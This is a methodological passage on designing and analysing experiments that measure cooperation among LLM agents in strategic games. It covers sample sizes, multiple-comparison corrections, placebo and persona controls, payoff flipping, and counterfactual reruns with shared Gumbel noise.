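Opponents can be handled in the same way. Changing the format of GPT-5.2's persona changed its cooperation by 27 points on average against four scripted opponents, but by 75 points when two copies of the model played each other, so a single opponent would have given a poor estimate of the general effect. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues, 2026) examines how many seeds it takes to rank models in strategic games. Ten open-weight models played one another in five two-player games,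 with 300 single-round games per pairing.

Their first measure, decision accuracy, is the share of model pairs that are ranked in the same order with fewer seeds as with all 300. It reached 95% with 20 seeds in Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, and with 200 in Colonel Blotto, where players divide their forces among battlefields. Relative to average scores, Cournot was the noisiest of the five games and Blotto the least noisy. Blotto still needed more seeds because nearly all the models spread their forces evenly and scored about the same. The number of runs a study needs therefore depends on the size of the differences between models as well as the noise.

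Decision accuracy overstates the reliability of large samples. A sample of 200 seeds drawn from the 300 contains two thirds of the data it is checked against, so some agreement is guaranteed. The ranking from all 300 seeds may also be wrong for models that are nearly tied.

The second measure adapts Miller's power formula and treats opponents as the clusters. If two models face the same *M* opponents *K* times each, the smallest gap that the study can detect is

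2.8 × √[(*ω*² + *σ*²_A/*K* + *σ*²_B/*K*) / *M*],

where *ω* is now the standard deviation of the gap across opponents, and *σ*_A and *σ*_B measure each model's variation between seeds. The share of detectable gaps levelled off at around 150 seeds, and in some games the comparisons never reached significance even with 300. The formula explains why. As *K* grows, the *σ* terms vanish and *ω* remains. With eight shared opponents, the detectable gap cannot fall below 2.8*ω*/√8, or about 0.99*ω*, however many seeds the researchers run. To find smaller gaps they would have to add opponents. If they wanted to compare the models against these eight opponents only, *ω* would drop out, and more seeds would keep helping.

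The figures of 150 and 200 seeds should not be copied into a cooperation study, because Mammadli and colleagues compared payoffs in five single-round games, none of which was a prisoner's dilemma or a public goods game. In later experiments, they tested programs that learn from round to round which model to use, but ran each matchup only once, for 300 rounds, to keep the cost down. What such a program learns early affects its later choices, so a single run cannot show whether it usually does well or was lucky at the start.

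### Many comparisons

Ten models give 45 pairs to compare. If all the models were equally cooperative, tests at the 5% level would produce two or three significant differences on average. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's methods to more than two models. In its simulations of four equally good models, testing all six pairs produced at least one false positive 19% of the time. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%.

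Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did afterwards. The recommended procedure starts with a single test of whether the models differ at all, followed by corrected comparisons between pairs only if they do. Leaving out a random effect distorted the results here too, but in the opposite direction. A mixed model with terms for subject areas but none for individual questions gave a standard error of 0.0157 instead of 0.0130, because it did not account for all six models having answered the same questions.

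Holm's method gives the same guarantee against false positives as Bonferroni's and detects more real effects. It compares the smallest of *k* P-values with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first P-value above its threshold. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* uses this method. Many other simulation studies don't correct for multiple comparisons, including *Internal vs. External* (2026), which uses ten seeds per condition to compare ways of writing rules for groups of agents and lists the missing correction among its limitations.

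A Bonferroni correction for 45 comparisons lowers the significance threshold to about 0.001, and keeping 80% power then takes roughly twice as many runs. It is often better to test fewer hypotheses. Lin suggests naming a small set of main comparisons in advance and applying Holm's method to those. For a limited set of exploratory tests, researchers can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the effects they declare. If the exploration is open-ended, they should report intervals without claiming significance.

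### Preregistration and adding runs in stages

None of these corrections can account for tests that a researcher ran but didn't report. Trying another prompt takes almost no effort, and someone who tries five independent versions of an ineffective treatment has a 23% chance that at least one will look significant. Preregistration, publishing the plan before collecting the data, makes such searches visible. Lin's list of what to fix in advance includes the model version, the prompts, the unit of analysis, the main comparisons and the stopping rule. Since prompts usually need some trial and error, Lin proposes first registering the plan for developing and checking the measure, then registering the experiment.

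A researcher can use a pilot of perhaps 30 runs per cell to estimate how much results vary, then put more runs where they vary more. Suppose agents cooperate about 50% of the time in one condition and 98% in the other. The standard deviations are 50 and 14 percentage points, and the most efficient way to split 400 runs is in that proportion, or about 312 and 88. An equal split would need about 527 runs for the same precision. Each batch should still include both conditions, because providers sometimes update a model without notice, and an update between batches would otherwise confound the comparison.

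Testing after every batch and stopping as soon as the result is significant raises the chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced tests at the usual 5% threshold, that chance is about 14%. Using a threshold of about 1.6% for each test brings it back to 5%.

Alternatively, the researcher can stop when the confidence interval is narrow enough, whatever the result, as Lin suggests. For a difference between two rates near 50%, an interval of plus or minus 5 points requires about 770 runs per condition. This rule needs a minimum number of runs and an interval method that remains reliable in small samples. Otherwise, three identical outcomes would give an interval of zero width, and the experiment would stop after three runs.

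## Controls for prompt wording

When a researcher edits a prompt to test a cause of cooperation, the wording can produce misleading results in two ways. The effect may disappear when the researcher rephrases the edit. The edit may also change more than the intended property, so that the effect is real but has a different cause from the one the researcher gives. Rewording the prompt tests for the first problem but can easily miss the second, because the new wording may introduce the same unintended change.

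*NetworkGames* gave agents personas based on the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. In prisoner's dilemmas between pairs of agents, the eight "feeling" types cooperated 76% of the time and the eight "thinking" types 22%. The pattern was much the same when the official Myers-Briggs descriptions replaced the original persona texts. But three of the original "feeling" personas, and none of the "thinking" ones, include the line "Value harmony and cooperation", which is close to an instruction in a game where one of the moves is called COOPERATE. The gap remained in a third version that gave only the name of the type, so the line is not needed to produce the effect. However, the name alone may suggest much the same thing to a model trained on text about the types.

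### One persona in three formats

When Ye and colleagues rewrote their strategic persona as a bullet list, they also tested a third format, a two-column table. Their follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, gives figures for both changes. The table shows how many percentage points cooperation changed by when two copies of a model played each other:

| Model | Paragraph → list | Paragraph → table |
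|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the paragraph, 97.0% with the table and 23.0% with the list. Someone who compared only the paragraph and the table would have concluded that format doesn't affect this model's cooperation. They would have concluded the same about DeepSeek if they had compared only the paragraph and the list.

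The list also changed the wording as well as the layout. The paragraph begins "You are a strategic participant" and mentions staying competitive in its last few words. The list drops that opening and ends with a separate command, "Stay strategic and competitive". A stricter test of layout would keep every word of the paragraph and add only line breaks and bullets.

Results against scripted opponents suggest that another difference in wording went unnoticed. Against a script that always cooperates, a player earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with the table than with the paragraph, the largest gap these payoffs allow, so the agents with the table must have defected in every round, including the first, before they had seen a move. Yet pairs of agents with the same table cooperated 97% of the time in the follow-up. Unless something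 else changed between the two studies, the first-round prompts for the two kinds of game must have differed. The difference may be the name for the other player, which is "Opponent" in the published templates for games against scripts and "Other agent" in those for games between two models.

### Rewording the game and the history

Ye and colleagues also kept the paragraph persona and rewrote the rules of the game. A moralised version described the two moves as cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person. They report that this version raised cooperation more consistently than any other change they made to the instructions. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, the moralised rules raised cooperation by 19.3 points in GPT-5.2 and 2.2 points in DeepSeek. The changes in Claude (+0.8) and Gemini (−9.0) were not significant.

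The GPT-5.2 result is hard to reconcile with the persona experiment, in which the same model with the same paragraph persona cooperated 98.2% of the time. A rise of 19.3 points is possible only if cooperation with the standard rules was below 81%. Either the two baselines differed in some part of the prompt or the model's behaviour changed between batches. A researcher can detect such a discrepancy by including one identical condition in every experiment.

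The format of the history mattered less. Showing past rounds as a table or as sentences, with or without summary statistics, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points. The largest difference for Gemini was 13.8 points, which was not statistically significant but does not rule out a sizeable effect.

All these figures measure how much rewording changes the level of cooperation. To find out whether a treatment effect holds across wordings, a researcher has to reword the treated and untreated prompts in the same way and compare the effects, analyzing the wordings as a sample of possible wordings.

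### An audit scheme and its critics

Ye and colleagues turned these tests into a checklist called TRAILS, which lists 13 aspects of a simulation that a researcher might vary. Eight belong to the simulated system, such as the model, the length of memory and the network that connects the agents. The other five concern how the prompt presents that system:

- the format of the text
- the order and placement of instructions
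- the choice of words
- the way the prompt presents past events
- the order in which interactions occur

A researcher using the scheme first states the claim and what must stay the same for it to hold, such as the direction of an effect. The researcher then chooses the variations, registers them and a success criterion, runs the variations and reports the size of each change. Finally, the researcher labels the claim robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive.

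When a prompt variation changes cooperation, the classification of the claim depends on whether the variation has a meaningful counterpart in what is being modelled. People respond to moral language, so if cooperation changes with the moral language of the rules, the claim is limited in scope and must name the language used. If cooperation changes with the use of bullet points, the claim depends on the implementation. This distinction requires judgement, and registering the classification in advance prevents researchers from rescuing a fragile claim by deciding afterwards that a variation was meaningful. Ye and colleagues do not present their case studies as preregistered.

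An audit can also give a wrong result by chance. Both studies include a simulated social network in which 100 GPT-5.2 agents discuss AI regulation, with 30 runs per condition. In the first study, showing agents ten posts instead of five made them interact more with like-minded agents, while making agents active more often had no significant effect. In the follow-up, making agents active more often had a significant effect, while showing them more posts did not. Unless the simulation changed between the studies, a researcher who ran only one of these audits would have drawn the wrong conclusion about at least one of the two settings.

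Ye and colleagues accept that every method, including surveys and older kinds of simulation, is sensitive to arbitrary choices. They reply to critics who raise this against such audits that other fields have developed routines for handling it, such as rerunning an analysis under many reasonable specifications. The size of the problem also matters. In GPT-5.2, switching from a paragraph to a list lowered cooperation by a larger amount than 15 steps of reasoning did in GPT-4o.

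Another objection is that these checks require too many runs. Testing every combination of the 13 aspects, with two settings each, would take 8,192 set-ups. Ye and colleagues answer that exploratory claims need only light checks, claims about mechanisms need more, and claims meant to guide policy need the most. They add that researchers can concentrate on whatever is most likely to affect the claim. Changing one aspect at a time takes only 14 set-ups, or 420 runs at 30 runs each, though it misses interactions. This is feasible for short games, as Han and colleagues' much larger experiment on payoffs showed. The objection is stronger for long simulations with many agents.

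### When an edit changes unstated facts

Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, used a shopping simulation to show how changing one stated fact alters what a model assumes about unstated ones. They had GPT-4o mini play a customer looking at one of 40 supermarket products, at 11 prices from zero to twice the regular price, and asked it to fill in missing details. When the product's price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and a later expiry date.

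They then asked whether the simulated customer would buy. In a survey of 991 people with the same products and prices, purchases fell as the price rose. The simulated customers bought more as the price rose from zero towards its usual level, and less as it rose further. The initial increase in purchases remained even without the zero price.

Gui and Toubia set the prices themselves, which would have prevented confounding in an ordinary experiment. Survey respondents have a purchase history before they read the price, but a simulated customer has none until the model infers one, and the model can use the price to do so. A persona or a payoff table might have the same effect. An agent described as selfish could assume that the other players are selfish too and defect for that reason. Gui and Toubia did not test games, so this is only a possibility.

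Such inferences do not bias an estimate of how adding a certain sentence affects GPT-4o's rate of defection, because they are part of how the sentence has its effect. But if the same estimate is used to claim that selfish aims make GPT-4o defect, it is wrong by however much the inferred facts contribute.

### Why ambiguous prompts cannot work

Gui and Toubia trace the problem to ambiguity. They define a prompting strategy as a function *s* that turns each question *q* a researcher might ask into a prompt *s*(*q*). The strategy is ambiguous if two questions with different correct answers lead to the same prompt:

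*s*(*q*₁) = *s*(*q*₂), although the answers to *q*₁ and *q*₂ differ.

The model receives only the prompt, which does not specify which of the two questions the researcher meant. An answer that is right for one question is wrong for the other, however capable the model is.

A prompt that states a price and asks whether the customer buys could stand for either of these questions:

- What would customers do if someone set the price to this value? In Judea Pearl's notation the answer is P(*Y* | do(*D*)), where *D* is the price and *Y* the purchase.
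- What do customers do in places where the price happens to be this value? The answer is P(*Y* | *D*).

Most text that models learn from describes prices that nobody assigned at random, so a model may well answer the second question when the researcher meant the first. The proof shows that no model can answer both correctly from the same prompt, but it does not show which question a given model answers, or that ambiguity produced the odd demand curve. The evidence that ambiguity produced the curve is the way the model filled in the missing details and the improvement from clearer prompts.

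Stating the missing facts can create a new problem, because each fact in a prompt attracts attention that it might not get in life. When Gui and Toubia told simulated customers that a rival to Coca-Cola cost $8.26, the customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than that and otherwise refused. Real shoppers often don't know the rival's price. In another test, they gave the model more and more facts about each customer. With 14 demographic facts, its predicted purchase rates were off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a measure of how readily the customer spends money cut the error to 9.7 points, but with 25 facts it rose again to 20.3.

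### Revealing the design

Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment. They added to their prompt that the price was drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the draw. This reduced errors in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. In GPT-4o mini, the average error fell from 53.2 points to 39.7, which is still large. Fine-tuning on the survey data helped much more, reducing the error to 13.4 points with the original prompt and 11.3 with the revised one.

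However, the revised prompt is a compound treatment. It mentions randomisation and also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so some of the improvement may come from the new role. A prompt that kept the expert role but didn't mention randomisation would separate the two effects.

Telling the model about the experimental design also has a drawback, which matters more for studies of AI agents than for shopping forecasts. Researchers normally hide the design from human participants because people who guess a study's purpose may act as they think the experimenter wants. A language model told that it was randomly assigned a selfish persona can probably guess the hypothesis too. And if the researcher asks it to predict how a selfish agent would play, its answer is a forecast rather than a move in the game. Forecasts are fine when the goal is to predict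 people, but a study of how AI agents behave needs the model to play the game itself.

A compromise is to tell the model only enough to rule out the false inference. In a study of payoffs, the prompt could include a sentence saying that the payoffs were drawn at random and so give no information about the other player. This sentence doesn't mention any behaviour the researcher hopes to see. The researcher can run the treatment with and without it. If the effect is about the same, inferences from the payoffs probably play little part. If the effect changes, the sentence may have removed an inference or hinted at the study's purpose. Asking the model in separate conversations what it expects the other player to do, and what it thinks the study is about, would help decide between these explanations.

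### Placebo prompts

A placebo prompt copies the form of a treatment without its active ingredient. It should have the same length and layout and appear in the same place, but say something irrelevant to the choice. Comparing the treatment with the placebo, and not with an unchanged prompt, removes the effect of having extra text at all:

treatment − nothing = (placebo − nothing) + (treatment − placebo).

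Only the last term is due to the content. Length is best measured in tokens, using the model's own tokeniser, because texts with the same number of words can have different numbers of tokens. No filler is perfectly neutral. A model may respond to a paragraph about the weather as if it meant that the game was unimportant, or as if it had a hidden meaning. Using several unrelated fillers is therefore better than using one, and large differences between their results suggest that some are not neutral.

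In *The Power of Stories*, Großmann, Ivanova and colleagues used placebos in an experiment on narrative priming, in which agents are given a story before they act. Four copies of Llama 3.1 70B played a five-round public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5, and the researchers ran 100 games per story. According to the system prompt, the agent's behaviour was influenced by a bedtime story its mother had read to it every night. Eight stories were about cooperation, such as a folktale in which everyone has to help pull up a giant turnip. Two were nonsense stories of 305 and 320 tokens, close to the length of most of the others. In two further conditions, agents received either no story or a ten-token instruction to pursue their own reward.

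When all four agents had the same story, most of the cooperation stories led to higher contributions than the nonsense stories, and two led to nearly full contribution. But both nonsense stories ranked above no story. A researcher who compared the turnip tale only with an empty prompt would have attributed to its theme an increase that any story might produce. One nonsense story even ranked above a cooperation story, a summary of the *Odyssey*.

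The placebos were more informative when the researchers replaced one agent with a free-rider that never contributed. Four of the eight cooperation stories then ranked below both nonsense stories, though above the no-story condition. The theme of those four stories gave no visible advantage with such a partner.

The nonsense stories were not entirely neutral, since Großmann and colleagues describe the theme of one as curiosity and self-reward, which could discourage contributions. They also warn that they did not control the stories' emotional tone or complexity. Their measurements suggest that neither length nor a cheerful tone explains the ranking. The story with the highest contributions, about an old man who teaches his sons to stay united, was the shortest of the eight and had the least positive tone.

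Vocabulary is a more serious alternative explanation. The cooperation stories contain many words about teamwork, and in preliminary tests those words still increased cooperation without the narrative, though apparently by less. One placebo prompt would remove the narrative by scrambling the order of the words. Another would keep a similar story about people who succeed together but avoid words such as "share" or "together".

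Großmann and colleagues also report that the benefit of the stories reversed when agents in a group had different stories, because the agents told to pursue their own reward then earned the most. This result measures earnings, not the stories' effect on contributions. In a public goods game, whoever contributes least earns most, so the agents with cooperation stories may have earned less because the stories still led them to contribute more.

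### Flipping the payoffs

A model trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma may recognise the game and play a familiar strategy without using the payoffs in the prompt. To test for this, the researcher can swap the consequences of the two moves but keep their names, so that "defect" becomes the cooperative move. An agent should then switch to the other word if it is following the payoffs rather than the names.

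Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, ran this test on the first round of a repeated game, with 20 runs per condition. The first prompt named the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The second left out the name but kept the prisoners and the words "cooperate" and "defect". The third described a competition in which two players lose money by choosing X or Y. The table shows how often each model chose the move that the payoffs made cooperative, first with the standard payoffs and then with the flipped ones.

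| Prompt | GPT-4o, with reasoning | GPT-4o, without | Mistral-Nemo, with reasoning | Mistral-Nemo, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game named | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Name left out | 100% → 35% | 100% → 70% | 90% → 15% | 100% → 0% |
| X and Y | 95% → 100% | 75% → 70% | 89% → 75% | 100% → 90% |

When the prompt named the game, both models chose the word "cooperate" every time, whatever payoffs it led to. Their written reasoning mentioned tit-for-tat, a strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the partner's last move. A cooperation rate of 100% in the standard game would therefore not have shown how these models weigh the payoffs. When the moves were labeled X and Y, both models mostly chose the cooperative move under either set of payoffs.

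Ong suggests that reasoning may strengthen a model's assumptions, because GPT-4o adapted less often with reasoning (35%) than without it (70%) in the second version. But with 20 runs per condition, this difference has a P-value of about 0.06 (Fisher's exact test), and in the third version reasoning was associated with more adaptation.

The third prompt changed several things together, including the story, the unit of the payoffs and the names of the moves, so it doesn't show which change mattered. The order of the rules is another possible explanation. The standard prompt first describes the outcome when both players choose X, and the flipped prompt starts with both choosing Y. A model that picked the first move mentioned in the rules would appear to follow the payoffs perfectly. Randomising the order of the rules separately from the payoffs would exclude this explanation.

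### Randomising the names of the moves

Even when the moves have neutral names such as X and Y, a model may choose one name more often for reasons unrelated to the game. Randomising which name goes with the cooperative move in each run, as Affonso did, keeps this bias from favouring cooperation or defection on average. The order in which the prompt lists the moves needs to be randomised separately, since a model may tend to choose whichever comes first.

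Randomisation removes the bias, but the preference still weakens the measured effect. Suppose a share *b* of decisions goes to a favourite name regardless of the payoffs. Half of those decisions will count as cooperation in every condition, so the treatment cannot change them, and

measured effect = (1 − *b*) × effect on the remaining decisions.

If *b* is 40%, a treatment that lowers cooperation by 30 points in the other decisions will appear to lower it by only 18 points overall. Researchers can estimate *b* if they record which name had which meaning in each run. A model that always picks the same name would show exactly 50% cooperation under every treatment, which is easy to mistake for indifference between the two options.

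Neutral move names are especially useful in persona studies. If a persona prompt includes "You are cooperative" and a move is called "cooperate", a model can choose that move by matching the words, without using any information about the game.

### Controls for one claim about a persona

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether an agent cooperates less in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma when its persona makes it care only about its own points. The researcher gives the moves neutral names and randomises their meanings and order. The prompt doesn't name the game or tell the agent to maximise anything. The example has five conditions, with invented cooperation rates. Each persona text has 13 words, and the researcher would adjust the texts so that they also have the same number of tokens.

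| Condition | Text added to the prompt | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | (none) | 80% |
| Placebo | You are Alex. You usually take the early train to work on weekdays. | 72% |
| Shared aim | You are Alex. You care only about how many points both players earn. | 76% |
| Selfish aim | You are Alex. You care only about how many points you yourself earn. | 40% |
| Mention only | Alex played before you. Alex cared only about how many points Alex earned. | 66% |

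Without the controls, the researcher would report that the selfish persona lowers cooperation by 40 percentage points. The placebo shows that 8 of those come from having any persona, which leaves 32. The shared aim also tells the agent to care only about game points, but cooperation is 36 percentage points higher than with the selfish aim. The drop therefore depends on whose points the agent cares about, not on the mention of points or the word "only". In the last condition, where the agent reads about selfishness but isn't told to be selfish, cooperation is 6 percentage points below the placebo. Up to 6 of the 32 might therefore come from the words themselves or from what they suggest about other players.

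Other results would count against the claim. If cooperation were also about 40% with the placebo, any short persona would be enough to lower it. If it were about 40% with the shared aim, a focus on points would be the more likely cause. If it were about 40% when the prompt only mentions a selfish player, the agent would not need selfish aims of its own for cooperation to fall.

Each condition should have several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on incidental details such as a train or a character called Alex. Ten wordings with 40 runs each make 400 runs per condition and 2,000 across the five conditions, and each run takes only one decision. The researcher can then repeat the placebo and selfish-aim conditions with a prompt that names the prisoner's dilemma and calls the moves "cooperate" and "defect". If the difference in cooperation between the two conditions is much larger with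 that prompt, studies that use those words probably overstate how much a persona changes cooperation by changing the agent's aims.

The persona may still have changed what the agent believes about the other player. To check, the researcher can give the model the same prompts in separate conversations and ask how likely the other player is to cooperate. If the answer is 70% with the placebo and 40% with the selfish aim, the persona has changed the agent's belief as well as its aim, and an agent that cooperates only when it expects cooperation would defect for either reason. Stating the probability in every prompt would hold the belief fixed, but it would also draw the agent's attention to the other player's likely move, much as the rival's price did for the simulated Coca-Cola customers.

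## Rerunning the same interaction with one thing changed

Controls for wording compare one set of runs with another, so they give average differences. Researchers can also take a single recorded game, change one sentence, move or agent, and play it again. A matched rerun shares the original game's history, random draws, or both.

| What the rerun shares | How the researcher runs it | What it can show |
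|---|---|---|
| History | Restart from a saved round with fresh draws | What usually follows from that point, with and without the change |
| Random draws | Play both versions from the first round with the same random numbers | The average effect, often with fewer runs |
| Both | Restart from a saved round and reuse the random numbers that came after it | What would have happened in that particular run |

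Suppose an agent with a selfish persona defects in round six. A researcher restarts the game at round six without the persona, and the agent cooperates. This doesn't show that the persona caused the defection, because with new random draws the agent might have cooperated even with the persona. Restarting 100 times with the persona and 100 times without it would show how much the persona changes the chance of defection at that point. To find out whether the persona made the difference in the recorded game, the researcher also needs the random draws from that game.

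*CoEvolve* (2026), a method for improving teams of AI agents, matches each rerun to the original attempt only by their shared history. It takes a failed attempt at a task, keeps the record up to a chosen point, removes one agent and lets the rest of the team continue. If the new attempt succeeds, the removal may have helped, but the full team might also have succeeded on a second try. Rerunning the full team from the same point would show how often it does.

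### Storing the noise behind a move

The Gumbel-max method is a way of writing the sampler, the software that draws each token, so that all the chance lies in a set of numbers that a researcher can store. With two moves, it works like this:

1. Take the natural logarithm of each move's probability.
2. Add a random number to each. These numbers come from the Gumbel distribution and equal −ln(−ln *u*), where *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
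3. Choose the move with the higher total, and store the two random numbers.
4. Change the prompt, compute the new probabilities, add the stored numbers and again choose the higher total.

If the noise is fresh each time, steps 1 to 3 pick each move exactly as often as its probability requires, so the method does not alter cooperation rates. Suppose the stored noise is 0.5 for cooperating and 0.6 for defecting, and a change to the prompt lowers the probability of cooperation from 0.6 to 0.45:

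| | Total for cooperating | Total for defecting | Move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt (0.6 and 0.4) | −0.51 + 0.5 = −0.01 | −0.92 + 0.6 = −0.32 | Cooperate |
| Changed prompt (0.45 and 0.55) | −0.80 + 0.5 = −0.30 | −0.60 + 0.6 = 0.00 | Defect |

With this noise, the agent cooperates whenever its probability of cooperating is above about 52.5%, so a change that raised the probability from 60% to 70% could not have made it defect.

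Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, extended the method to whole texts. Storing a noise value for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so they saved the random number generator's state at each step and recreated the noise when needed.

In one test, Llama 3 8B wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who searches for a golden island and ends up alone. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh noise, the new story departed from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it matched until the sighting of the island, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. The new name had slightly changed the probabilities of later tokens, and eventually one of those changes was enough to alter a word.

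Researchers who did not store the noise can still infer what it might have been. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) sample noise from the values that would have produced the observed text. At each position, they sample a total for the token the model chose, then lower totals for all the other tokens. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so this method gives a range of possible counterfactuals. In the example above, if the researcher knew only that the agent cooperated when its probability of cooperating was 60%, the chance that it would have defected had that probability been 45% is (0.60 − 0.45)/0.60, or 25%.

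### Same cooperation rates, different counterfactuals

The figure of 25% depends on the assumption that the sampler uses the Gumbel-max method. Other assumptions produce the same cooperation rates of 60% and 45% but different answers:

| Assumed link between the two versions | Chance that an agent that cooperated would have defected |
|---|---|
| Same Gumbel noise | 25% |
| Unrelated noise | 55% |
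| Reversed noise | 92% |

The reversed sampler is contrived. It draws a number between 0 and 1 and selects cooperation if the number is below 0.60 under the original prompt, or above 0.55 under the changed prompt. No experiment that measures only cooperation rates can rule it out, because every sampler in the table yields the same rates.

With more than two options, even natural samplers disagree. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes:

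| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| After the change | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

A simple sampler divides a line from 0 to 1 into one segment per outcome, each as long as that outcome's probability, and picks the outcome whose segment contains a random number. Suppose it originally picked outcome 2. If the segments are in numerical order, the same random number gives outcome 3 after the change, even though outcome 3 has become less likely. If the segments for outcomes 3 and 4 are swapped, the same number gives outcome 4.

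The Gumbel-max method excludes the switch to outcome 3 because it replaces an outcome only with one whose probability has risen relative to the original outcome's. Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability and present it as a plausible assumption that cannot be tested with data.

For a simulated agent, however, the researcher can inspect the sampler, because it is a program. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, uses the Gumbel-max method. For an agent with this sampler, there is a definite answer to what move it would have made in a given run if one thing had been different. If the researcher swapped in another sampler, the agent would cooperate just as often, but the answer would change for some runs. These answers therefore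 depend on the sampler as well as the model.

### When shared draws save runs

Shared random draws, which statisticians call common random numbers, are also useful when the goal is only an average effect, because they are another way of pairing runs. If *Y*₁ and *Y*₀ are the outcomes with and without the treatment, and a study has *M* pairs of runs, the variance of the estimated effect is

[Var(*Y*₁) + Var(*Y*₀) − 2 Cov(*Y*₁, *Y*₀)] / *M*.

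With independent draws, the covariance is zero. Sharing draws helps if it makes the covariance positive, which happens when draws that lead to cooperation in one version tend to do so in the other.

In the example with cooperation rates of 60% and 45%, the variance of a single pair's difference is 0.24 + 0.25 = 0.49 with independent draws. With shared Gumbel noise, the covariance is 0.18 and the variance falls to about 0.13, so 100 pairs are as informative as about 380 independent ones. (Sharing draws is useful mainly when agents write text first or play several rounds, since a researcher can read the probabilities of a single-token move directly.)

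Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the technique on benchmark questions, not games. When they compared two small Llama models on computer science questions, they needed 40% fewer samples to reach the same precision with shared draws. The reduction was as much as 75% for very similar models, such as a model and a compressed copy of it, and close to zero for very different models. In a cooperation study comparing two prompts that differ by one sentence, the reduction might be large at the start of a run and close to zero once the agents' texts have diverged.

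Adewunmi and Aickelin (2013) warn in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* that common random numbers do not always reduce variance, and that the only way to check is to repeat the runs without them. That seems too pessimistic, because a researcher can estimate the covariance from the paired runs.

Sharing random draws between paired runs changes any result that depends on the pairing, though it leaves the average effect the same. With independent draws, the agent in the example cooperates under the original prompt but not the changed one in 33% of pairs, and does the reverse in 18%. With shared Gumbel noise, these figures fall to 15% and zero. A study that reports the share of runs "flipped" by a treatment therefore has to state how it paired the runs.

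### Keeping the draws aligned

Using the same seed in both versions often doesn't give each event the same random number in both. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers but not what the program uses each number for. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, illustrate this with a simulated epidemic. Adding a vaccine with no effect should leave the epidemic unchanged, but if the program draws a number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked, every later event gets a different number than it would have without the vaccine, and the epidemic takes another course.

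The same thing can happen in a social dilemma. If the treatment lets agents exchange messages, generating each token uses up random numbers, so later moves receive different ones. A longer explanation before a move has the same effect.

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, give each type of decision its own stream of random numbers. In some of their disease simulations, this reduced the number of runs needed more than tenfold. Buffalo and colleagues go further and compute each random number from the seed and a label for the event:

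noise for an event = *g*(seed, event label).

For a game between language models, the label could include the run, the round, the agent, the type of output (message, explanation or move) and the token's position within that output. The noise for an agent's round-six move would then stay the same however much the agent had written beforehand. A researcher can test the program by adding a step that draws random numbers without using them. If any move changes, the draws are misaligned.

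Labels cannot keep two explanations aligned once their wording differs. If one version has an extra word, the noise that selected "trust" in the original may apply to a different part of the sentence. The noise still makes the rerun reproducible, but from that point on it does little to keep the two texts similar.

### Models that hide their randomness

All of this requires control over the sampler, which researchers have with open-weight models but usually not with hosted ones, whose answers can vary even at temperature 0. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) found that a local model replayed its answers exactly when it used a fixed seed and handled one request at a time. For hosted models, Shah recommends reporting how often a replay reproduces the original action.

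Researchers can still match on history if they include replays in which nothing changes. In *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with Werewolf, a game in which players try to vote out hidden opponents. They saved 30 seven-player games at the start of each in-game day, then replayed the days with one player's speech made simpler or more elaborate. The agents ran on a hosted DeepSeek model.

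When Li and colleagues replayed a day without changing anything, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from the original game. When they replayed it with speeches rewritten in simpler language, about 16.3% differed. The estimated effect of the wording is therefore only about 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Without the unchanged replays, the full 16.3% would have seemed to come from the wording. To reduce noise, the researchers also reused the same model responses in every version of a day up to the first rewritten speech.

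An edit can change more than the researcher intended, even when the histories match. In the same study, a model rewrote speeches to be more or less polite, and two reviewers checked them. They agreed that the meaning was preserved in only 8% of the speeches rewritten in the most indirect style.

An agent may also act on an outside system whose behaviour involves chance. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) examines what such an agent would have reported to its user if the user had worded the request differently under the same conditions. Keeping the conditions the same includes holding the outside system's randomness fixed, which is easier in a simulated game because the outside system is the researcher's own program.

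### Open-loop replays and closed-loop reruns

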